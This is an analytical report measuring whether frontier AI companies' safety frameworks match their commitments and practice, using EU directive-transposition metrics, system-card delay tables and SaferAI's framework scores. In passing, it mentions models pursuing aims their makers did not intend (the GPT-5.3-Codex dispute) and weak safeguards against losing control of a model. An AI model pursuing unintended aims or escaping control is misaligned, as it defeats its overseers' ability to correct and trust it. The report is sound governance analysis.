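# Measuring the gap between frontier AI safety commitments and operational practice

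## What AI companies have promised and what there is to measure

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in September 2023, and governments have since based laws on them. California already requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act includes a comparable duty, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

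A framework published on a company's website is weak evidence of what happens inside the company. Outsiders can read the framework, use the model, and read the system card, which is the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards. They seldom see staff discuss whether a worrying test result counts. The European Union has had a similar problem for decades. Many of its laws are directives, which require member states to achieve a result but let them write the national laws to do it. A state can write a good law and then fail to apply it, so officials and researchers measure how well states write these laws separately from how well they apply them. The same approach works for AI companies, within limits.

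### What is in a safety framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks differ considerably in detail but share most of their parts. Each covers a list of risks. Most companies name biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and six name the automation of AI research. A few include other kinds of risk, such as child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination in Cohere's framework.

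Nine of the twelve frameworks define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. Companies check whether a model has reached a threshold with tests that range from exam-like questions to trials in which novices attempt a task with the model's help. Seven frameworks include an intention to draw out the model's full ability during testing, because tests that draw out less make a model look safer than it is. Eleven companies promise to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and all twelve promise measures against misuse once customers can use the model. Nine frameworks contain conditions for holding back a release, and eight contain conditions for stopping development.

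In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR compared, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI will not release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The next threshold, "Critical", includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and at that level OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided in part by more than 100 experts, calls rules of this form if-then commitments.

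That rule contains several commitments, meaning promises that an observer could separately judge kept or broken. OpenAI promises to test for the capability, to add safeguards if the model has it, and to hold the model back until the safeguards are good enough. A system card will often show whether a test took place, but OpenAI itself judges whether the help was "meaningful" and the safeguards sufficient.

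Explicit quantitative risk thresholds would make this easier, but Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks typically lack them, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. xAI and the coding company Magic rely more than the others on benchmark scores, which outsiders can at least check but which do not measure risk. Companies have since written more, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks. Its reviewers still found some without quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to decide.

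### From pledges to legal duties

The first joint promises came slightly before the frameworks, in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have internal and external experts test models before release, to protect unreleased weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Other companies joined later. The commitments did not require companies to write down thresholds or to state in advance what they would do on reaching one.

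At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and METR counts four more signatories since then. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that would define the thresholds at which risks became intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Signatories therefore have two sets of promises to keep, the Seoul commitments and those in their own frameworks, and a company can publish a framework as agreed but then fail to follow it.

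California gave this arrangement legal force with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). Its heaviest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Because the company must "implement" and "comply with" its own framework, departing from it could breach state law. The statute also bars materially false or misleading statements about that compliance.

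The company still largely decides what goes into its framework. It must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds, but the legislature set none itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. As of mid-November 2026, no California law set a substantive standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The state's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to go further (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, early December 2026).

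New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Another firm, Davis Polk, summarises the main duty on large developers as implementing, publishing and adhering to a framework. As of December 2026, that duty is still some weeks from taking effect, but registration for developers has opened. On 17 November the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

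The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The delay to December 2027, mentioned in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, concerns high-risk AI systems, which a separate part of the Act covers.

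The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 contains the explicit duty to have a framework. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the Act. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. According to the European Commission, the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers with the most advanced models. Providers that sign this chapter must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework that sets measurable risk tiers and assigns responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these responsibilities as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assigning them helps outside observers, who need to know whom to ask about a rule. However, under the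 requirements that METR (2025) drew from the Code, the framework describes "implemented and planned" processes together, so observers have to separate what a company claims to do already from what it plans to do later.

A company may also have two frameworks. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the statute and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on tracking by the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher considers the compliance document significantly thinner. Anyone who reports that Anthropic "follows its framework" needs to name the document and version.

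### The life of a directive

An EU directive passes through five steps before it reaches the people whose behaviour it is supposed to change. One example is the Working Time Directive, which limits the average working week to 48 hours, with some exceptions.

The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, first adopt the directive and set a deadline. Each member state then has to transpose it, or write the limit into its own labour law, and notify the Commission of the measures it has taken. Hospitals then have to apply the law when they draw up rotas, and inspectors have to check those rotas. If something goes wrong at any point after adoption, the Commission can open an infringement procedure, which may end before the EU's Court of Justice.

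The Commission closely checks the paperwork on new directives. The European Court of Auditors' *Putting EU law into practice* (2018) distinguishes three checks: whether the state notified its measures by the deadline, whether it transposed every provision, and whether the national text accurately reflects the directive (conformity). To find failures of application, the Commission depends on complaints and its own investigations, and a hospital's rota is much harder for it to check than the labour code.

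The steps for an AI company line up fairly well:

| Step | EU directive | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Parliament and Council agree the directive | Companies sign the Seoul commitments; legislators pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act |
| Transposition | Each state writes national law | Each company writes its safety framework |
| Notification | The state reports its measures to the Commission | The company publishes the framework and, under the EU Code, gives it to the AI Office |
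| Application | Authorities, employers and others follow the law | Staff run the tests, apply the safeguards and hold back models |
| Enforcement | The Commission opens an infringement procedure | State attorneys general or the AI Office act, where a law applies |

The comparison with EU directives is weakest at transposition, when a member state writes a directive into national law. A directive sets a required result, such as a 48-hour limit, and an examiner can check the national law against it. SB 53 mostly lists topics for a company's framework to cover, so a vague framework may satisfy it. A member state also writes rules for hospitals and employers as well as for itself, while an AI company writes rules that only it will follow and usually interprets them too. For both reasons, compliance on paper means less for a company than for a state.

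### Four questions that people run together

Asking whether a company "honours its commitments" may mean asking any of four questions: whether it adopted a written policy, whether the policy conforms to what the company promised or what the law requires, whether staff apply it, and whether any of this reduces risk.

A company can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Suppose a company publishes its framework on the due date, so it has clearly adopted one. The framework has no rule for stopping development, although the company agreed in Seoul to stop if it could not contain a risk, so the text does not conform to the commitment. The staff may still follow every line of the framework, in which case application is good. But the tests may miss the one capability that matters, and then following the framework makes nobody safer. A rival with a stricter framework and careless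 staff would do well on conformity and badly on application, and an index that averaged the two would rate the companies alike.

The following sections measure adoption, conformity and application. They leave out risk reduction, so a high score for application does not establish safety. Measuring risk reduction needs a different kind of evidence, much of which does not exist. Bengio and colleagues list among the open gaps how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks, and how far mitigations work in real conditions. A year without a catastrophe could be due to good safeguards or to luck.

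### Why text and practice drift apart

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the best-known explanation of such gaps in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. The rules bring legitimacy, which brings money and support. But general rules don't always suit the particular work, so following them to the letter can be expensive, and rules from different sources may contradict one another. An organisation can respond by keeping the formal structure while letting daily work depart from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling lasts because the organisation avoids close inspection and the people involved assume one another's good faith.

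The theory predicts that the more governments, customers and investors reward an AI company for having a framework, the less the framework's existence reveals about the company's practice. This is only a prediction, since a company may also come to follow its rules once it has hired people to carry them out. In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a further case, means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation faithfully carries out a policy that does little to achieve its purpose. The company above with the blind tests is an example, and checking whether it applies its policy will not reveal the problem.

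The term "decoupling" describes a gap without assigning blame for it. Sometimes the people who publish a rule never intend to follow it. Sometimes the organisation lacks the staff, the time or, in AI, a working test. And sometimes the company and its critics interpret the same sentence differently in good faith.

The EU's experience suggests that innocent causes are common. When the European Court of Auditors surveyed member states and Commission departments, both most often linked problems with EU law to technically complex subject matter and the clarity of the legislation. States also cited differences in how they and the Commission interpreted the law. States have an obvious reason to prefer such explanations to bad faith, but the Commission's departments, which have less reason to, also pointed to complexity and clarity.

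A dispute from February 2026 shows how hard the causes are to separate at an AI company. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" in cybersecurity. Critics said this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, which it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. OpenAI's defence combines a disagreement over wording with a lack of capacity, and a suspicious reader will see both as pretence.

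Timing can help in judging cases like this. A company that publishes its reading of a rule before it knows a model's results, and keeps to that reading when it works against the company, has a fair claim to honest disagreement. A reading that first appears after the release it permits deserves less credit. There is still a wide range between honesty and pretence, because pressure can bias a judgement without anyone deciding to deceive. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but added that he did not believe the company had made unreasonable calls.

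### How little outsiders have checked

Few outsiders have tested whether companies do what they wrote. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that external assessments of compliance with the frameworks "so far remain limited" because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audits exist. They also cited an earlier study, which found that companies had fulfilled voluntary commitments unevenly, and took this as a sign that adherence will probably vary between companies and areas of risk.

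That conclusion is about missing evidence, so it supports neither the claim that companies ignore their frameworks nor the claim that they follow them. The newness of the documents will stop being a problem with time, but the shortage of audits may persist. California has created a tier of state-approved auditors, but Moses notes that nothing requires an AI company to hire one.

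## Counting whether the documents were published on time

The easiest things to measure about a promised document are whether it exists and when it appeared. The European Commission publishes such a count for EU directives every year in its Single Market Scoreboard, which tracks how member states carry out the rules of the EU's internal market. AI companies owe far fewer documents, with vaguer due dates, but much of the Commission's method still works once an observer has settled what was due and when.

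### How the Commission counts

The count begins with the member states' notifications, in which each state declares whether its measures cover the whole directive.

In its December 2025 figures, the European Commission included every directive with a deadline on or before 30 November 2025 and every notification that arrived by 5 December. The total was 1,022 directives, counting five regulations that also need national measures. A directive is outstanding in a state that has not notified all of it by the cut-off, even if the state has notified part of it.

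The transposition deficit is the share of directives that are outstanding:

**deficit of one state = directives not fully notified ÷ directives due × 100**

Spain had 27 of the 1,022 directives outstanding, the most of any state, so its deficit was 2.6%. Denmark had five outstanding, or 0.5%. The 27 states together had 316 missing transpositions out of a possible 1,022 × 27, so the EU average was 1.1%.

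National leaders set a target of 1% at the European Council of March 2007. With 1,022 directives, a state can have ten outstanding and still meet the target, as Greece did. Germany missed it with 11. The Commission has since lowered the target to 0.5%, which only Denmark and Slovakia now reach, but the Scoreboard's colours are still based on the old 1%.

A directive one week late adds as much to the deficit as one three years late. The Commission therefore also reports the average delay of outstanding directives, which was 9.7 months in December 2025. It separately counts directives overdue by two years or more, for which the European Council set a target of zero in 2002. Fifteen states met that target in 2025, up from nine a year earlier.

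Finally, the Commission gives each state a coloured card based on six indicators: the deficit, the change in the backlog over the year, the number of long-overdue directives, the average delay, the conformity deficit (the share of directives transposed incorrectly) and the length of infringement proceedings for late transposition. Each green result adds one point, each yellow adds nothing and each red subtracts one. States with two points or more get a green card, and those with minus two or fewer get a red one. In December 2025 there were 11 green cards and nine red.

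### What the averages hide

The average deficit of 1.1% doesn't show whether states were punctual, because most of the directives it covers have been due for long enough that even slow states have caught up. For the seven directives with the most recent deadlines, between September and November 2025, the deficit was 61.9%, or 117 missing transpositions out of a possible 189. These seven account for more than a third of the whole EU backlog. The deficit for the other 1,015 is about 0.7%.

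The average delay can also mislead. It fell from 11.9 to 9.7 months during 2025, while the deficit rose from 0.8% to 1.1%. The Commission gives two reasons for the shorter delay. States made real progress by clearing some of their oldest directives. Many deadlines also fell just before the cut-off, so the directives that states missed then were only weeks late and pulled the average down.

Norway, which follows most single market rules without being an EU member, by contrast cut its late directives from ten to six but saw its average delay rise from 16.6 to 34.9 months, presumably because it had dealt with the newer ones first. The average also covers only directives that are still outstanding, so one transposed three years late drops out of the figure on the day the state reports it.

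Even so, the deficit has strengths as a measure. Every state faces the same list, the same cut-off and a target that anyone can check with simple arithmetic. The Commission also breaks the backlog down by sector, which revealed that at least one state had failed to transpose seven of the 15 energy directives. It says that publishing the results encourages states to improve. The latest figures give little support to that claim, since 22 states met the 1% target in December 2024 and only 13 did a year later, although states might have done worse without the publicity.

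The main weakness is that a notification is the state's own claim. The Commission checks later whether the measures are complete, and it currently has very many notifications to examine. If it finds a gap and opens a case, the directive counts towards the deficit in the next edition. A state that declares itself finished too early can therefore look better than it should for a year.

A state with a good transposition deficit may also do poorly on other indicators. The Commission singles out Czechia and Denmark, whose results on most of the other indicators are average or worse. Denmark has five outstanding directives, the joint fewest in the EU. None of the six indicators measures whether anyone applies the law, so the deficit is an unreliable guide even to other aspects of transposition.

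### What an AI company owes and when

For AI companies, the natural unit to count is one document due from one company. The count should include the safety framework promised at Seoul, the system card for each release, and any report that a law requires at regular intervals.

The framework was due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

It is harder to judge whether system cards were published on time. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, commits the signatories to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations but sets no date for doing so. The day of release is a reasonable deadline because customers begin relying on the model that day. The signatories also promised to assess risks before deployment, so the results should already exist. Anyone who publishes a table of delays should still say that they chose this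 deadline themselves.

When a law requires periodic reports, it sets their due dates. If a company files its report confidentially, only the regulator can tell whether it was on time. Companies also promise regular reports voluntarily, sometimes without a date. Google promised in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". Such a report can never be late, so an observer should list it as undated and leave it out of the score.

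Another problem is that an AI company largely decides for itself whether a release is new enough to need a system card, whereas the Commission's list of directives is public and the same for everyone. On 12 February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the updated mode scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on one reasoning benchmark. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new card, and Gallagher infers that users had probably had the new model for those seven days. The card was a week late if that inference is right, but no card was due for the update if Google's account is correct.

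The count also depends on which releases qualify as major. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's cards, has seven entries dated between 26 August and 5 November 2026, and several are for audio models or smaller, cheaper models. If all the entries counted equally, on-time cards for minor models would offset a late card for the flagship, so it is better to count flagships separately. A model sold under two names should count once. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for example, are the same model with different safeguards and share a card.

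### The Seoul frameworks

By December 2025, ten of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework.

| Original signatories | Due | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 10 February 2025 | By August 2024 | None |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | 10 February 2025 | By December 2025 | Exact date unconfirmed |
| xAI (draft) | 10 February 2025 | February 2025 | 10 days at most |
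| xAI (full version) | 10 February 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 191 days |
| IBM, Samsung | 10 February 2025 | Related documents only | Depends on what counts |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 10 February 2025 | Not by December 2025 | About 10 months and running |

The table combines two lists. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the companies that have published and those that have not, and METR's December 2025 comparison includes the same twelve publishers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counts twelve. Two of the twelve, Magic and Nvidia, signed after the summit and are not in the table. The UK government last added signatories to its official list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, so an observer would need to know when each later signatory joined before calling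 it late.

IBM and Samsung show why someone has to check whether the published documents are complete. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. If those documents count, four of the sixteen signatories had published nothing by December 2025, a deficit of 25%. If they don't, the deficit is 38%. The Commission can settle such a question for a member state, but nobody is responsible for settling it for the Seoul commitments.

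xAI's delay also depends on what counts as a framework. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a document that it labelled a draft on every page and expected to apply only to "future models not currently in development". Where the thresholds should have been, it put placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". It planned to release an updated version within three months.

Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, gives that second deadline as 10 May. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported on 13 May that xAI had missed it. In its July *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025*, the Future of Life Institute (2025) was still urging xAI to improve its "current draft". xAI dated the full version 20 August.

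An observer could therefore report three different delays. If the draft counts, xAI was on time or nearly on time. The draft's file name includes the date 20 February, but a three-month deadline of 10 May implies that xAI published it on the first day of the summit. The full version was 102 days late measured from xAI's own May deadline and 191 days late measured from the Seoul deadline. Gallagher's figure of six months is based on the Seoul deadline.

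The last figure is the best measure of the Seoul commitment because the signatories promised to define thresholds, and a placeholder doesn't do that. The draft resembles a partial notification, which the Commission treats as outstanding. A company also can't extend a promise to governments by giving itself a new date. The 102 days are still worth recording as a breach of a separate promise.

xAI dated its next version 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and wrote that it complied with that law. So xAI missed a voluntary deadline by six months and then met a legal one. By then it only had to revise an existing document, which is easier than writing the first one, and a single company is thin evidence that legal deadlines work better. The same comparison would be worth making for every developer that has faced both.

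Publishing on time was also only part of the promise. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not kept all of their commitments. That finding covers what the frameworks said as well as whether they existed, so it doesn't mean that most companies missed the deadline.

### System cards for recent releases

The next table covers the two latest flagship releases from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as of early December 2026. A dash means that a date is unconfirmed, so the company may or may not have been late.

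| Release | Access began | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | None |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | — | 3 September 2026 | — |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | By 11 November 2026 | 2 days at most |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | — | 1 September 2026 | — |
| Google: Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | — | — |
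| Google: Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, for selected partners | By 13 October 2026 | 13 days at most |

OpenAI's latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, both came out on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the release date for Claude Fable 5.2. The system card was out by two days later, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The dates of the two September cards come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

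Google's Gemini 4 Argon is harder to score because it had more than one release. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 30 September Google gave the model only to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners and said that wider access would follow more testing. Google DeepMind's index dates the card 13 October, the same day Google published a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out the same month.

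The card was up to 13 days late if the delay is counted from the first outside use, but the delay would be shorter, and possibly zero, if counted from the wider release. The trial partners were already using the model and had at least as much reason as later customers to want the results, though Google could reasonably argue that a trial with vetted partners is part of testing. An observer should record both dates, since staged releases are common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* likewise announced access for a limited set of organisations first and for all paying users over the following days.

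Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Customers can't use a model that has only been announced, so 10 November is the better date to count from.

By 2 April 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in use without a model card, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that one was "forthcoming". Google published the card on 16 April, at least two weeks after the model came into use. The company denied having broken its commitments. It regarded the available model as a preview and said that a more detailed report would follow the final version. Measuring delays only from the date a company calls a release final would let the company choose its own deadline.

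The date on a card can be unreliable as well. Google DeepMind's index gives a single "published or updated" date for each card, so a revision can hide the day the card first appeared. The delay for Argon is therefore an upper limit. OpenAI includes a change log with its GPT-6.2 card, which helps. The safest method is to save a copy of the company's page on the day of release, or to look for one in a web archive.

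### Why the delay matters more than the rate

The Commission can use a cumulative rate because it has 27,594 combinations of state and directive, so one missing transposition barely changes the EU average. In a table of six releases, one missing card changes the rate by 17 percentage points. For a single company's Seoul framework, the rate can only be 0% or 100%, and it is the same whether the company published a day late or a year late.

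A rate also no longer shows that a document was late once the document appears. If a company makes ten releases a year and publishes every card two weeks late, and those periods never overlap, a card is missing on 140 days of the year. An observer who picks a cut-off date at random has a 62% chance of finding nothing missing, although the company has been late every time. The seven newest directives revealed the same problem in the EU, and nearly all of AI companies' documents are new.

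A two-week delay also matters more for a model than for a directive, which may stay in force for decades. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 69 days after the date on the Fable 5.1 card, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after the date on the GPT-6 Astra card. At that pace, a card published two weeks late is missing for about a fifth of the time its model is the company's newest.

Each delay should therefore have its own line and stay there after the company publishes, unlike in the Commission's average. For a missing document, the observer can give the delay so far and mark it as ongoing. With two releases per company, an average adds little. After ten or so releases, the median and the longest delay would together distinguish a company that is always slightly late from one that was very late once.

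A company that is pressured only to publish on time can respond by publishing a document with little detail. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out late and was six pages long, and Fortune quoted a governance expert who called its information on safety tests "meager". If Google had published the same six pages on the day of release, its delay would have been zero.

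## Checking what the frameworks say and how they change

A company or a member state can publish a document on time and still leave out what it promised. The European Commission therefore also checks conformity by comparing the national text with the directive. Outsiders can similarly compare AI companies' frameworks with what the companies promised, but the companies had no shared text to copy, and each can rewrite its own framework.

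### How a conformity check works

A lawyer sets out a table with each article of the directive in one column and the matching national provision beside it, then judges each pair. Three rows for the Working Time Directive and an invented member state might look like this:

| Directive | National law | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly work averages at most 48 hours, including overtime | "Ordinary hours" average at most 48 a week | Does not conform, because it omits overtime |
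| 11 hours' rest in every 24 | 12 hours' rest in every 24 | Conforms, and goes further |
| Four weeks' paid leave a year | No provision, but collective agreements cover most workers | Gap for workers without an agreement |

The national law may be worded differently or be stricter, as long as every worker gets at least the protection the directive requires. Small omissions can matter a lot. Under this invented law, for example, a hospital could schedule 48 ordinary hours and then add overtime.

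In December 2025 the EU's average conformity deficit, the share of directives transposed incorrectly, was 1.1%. This is the European Commission's 291 open infringement cases, which concerned 81 directives, divided by the 27,594 combinations of state and directive. Only four states met the target of 0.5%.

The figure therefore counts suspected errors that the Commission has decided to pursue. The Commission warns that it is still assessing several national measures and that only the Court of Justice can rule definitively that a state has transposed a directive incorrectly. The true deficit could be lower if states would win some of the open cases, or higher if errors remain in laws that nobody has examined yet. The reported deficit also depends on how many cases the Commission opens and closes. In 2025 it opened 92, up from 40 the year before, and closed 46, down from 102. Those changes would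 have raised the reported deficit even if no state had changed its law.

### Three possible yardsticks for AI companies

All 27 states transpose the same directive, so the left-hand column of the lawyer's table is the same for each. But each AI company writes its own framework, so an examiner first has to choose what to put in that column. The options are the Seoul pledge, the legal rules on what a framework must contain, and general risk management standards.

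An advantage of the Seoul pledge is that the companies publicly accepted the same wording. But it is short and lets each company choose its own thresholds, so it supports only a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a framework defines thresholds at all and whether the company promises to hold back a model whose risks it can't contain. Even these questions would expose gaps, since several of the frameworks METR compared lack thresholds or conditions for stopping development.

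The EU's Code of Practice is more detailed. The nearest equivalent to the lawyer's table is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares measures from the Code with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. One measure requires companies to specify which attackers their security should stop. Anthropic's security standard clearly defined which attackers were in and out of scope. Google DeepMind referred to general security levels without specifying the measures for each, because it expected those measures to change. The Institute found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

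This table still falls short of a conformity check because the Institute summarises each framework without judging whether it conforms. The table also includes facts about practice, such as which protections Anthropic applied to a particular model. A conformity check should exclude those facts, or a company with a poor written framework but good practice will seem to have a good framework. Meta never signed the Code, so a gap in its row doesn't breach the Code.

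Some of the Code's measures would be hard to satisfy with vague wording. One requires "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). A company that promised only to avoid "severe" risk would have trouble meeting it. However, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) includes a caution much like the Scoreboard's, that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act.

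California's SB 53 is a looser standard for checking a framework's wording, but it helps link the framework to each release. Developers must publish the results of the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks and disclose any involvement of outside evaluators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). They can do so in a system card.

California can seek up to $1 million per violation. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists failing to publish or update a framework and failing to report a critical safety incident among its examples. These violations are easy to prove because a document is missing. It is much less clear how a court would treat a framework that covers every required topic in empty phrases.

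General risk management standards, from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, are the most demanding of the three yardsticks, and an examiner can apply them to every company. But AI companies never agreed to meet them, so a low score means that a framework is weak by the standards of older industries, not that the company broke a promise.

### What SaferAI found

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI made the fullest comparison of this kind, assessing twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from established practice in high-risk industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them (including deciding how much risk is acceptable), treating them with safeguards, and governance.

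The researchers scored each framework on every criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. A company that wrote "we may consider" scored lower than one that wrote "we will". One researcher first assessed three groups of criteria and another assessed governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each score, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

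| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
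| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best-practice composite | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row is a composite of the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. An average company could therefore triple its score by copying clauses that others have published. Companies could gain the most in governance, where the composite scores 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and power companies have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and AI companies could adopt the same. In risk analysis the composite scores only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

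The companies did best at describing who decides whether to release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on that criterion. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that an outsider could verify. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

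The ranking depends heavily on the choice of documents. Stelling and colleagues counted only the frameworks and placed Meta one point above Google DeepMind. Two other projects, AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index, also counted research and model cards, and both rated Google higher than Meta. AI Lab Watch gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in their ranking. Their published reasoning makes favouritism easier to detect, but a second team with no such tie should rescore G42.

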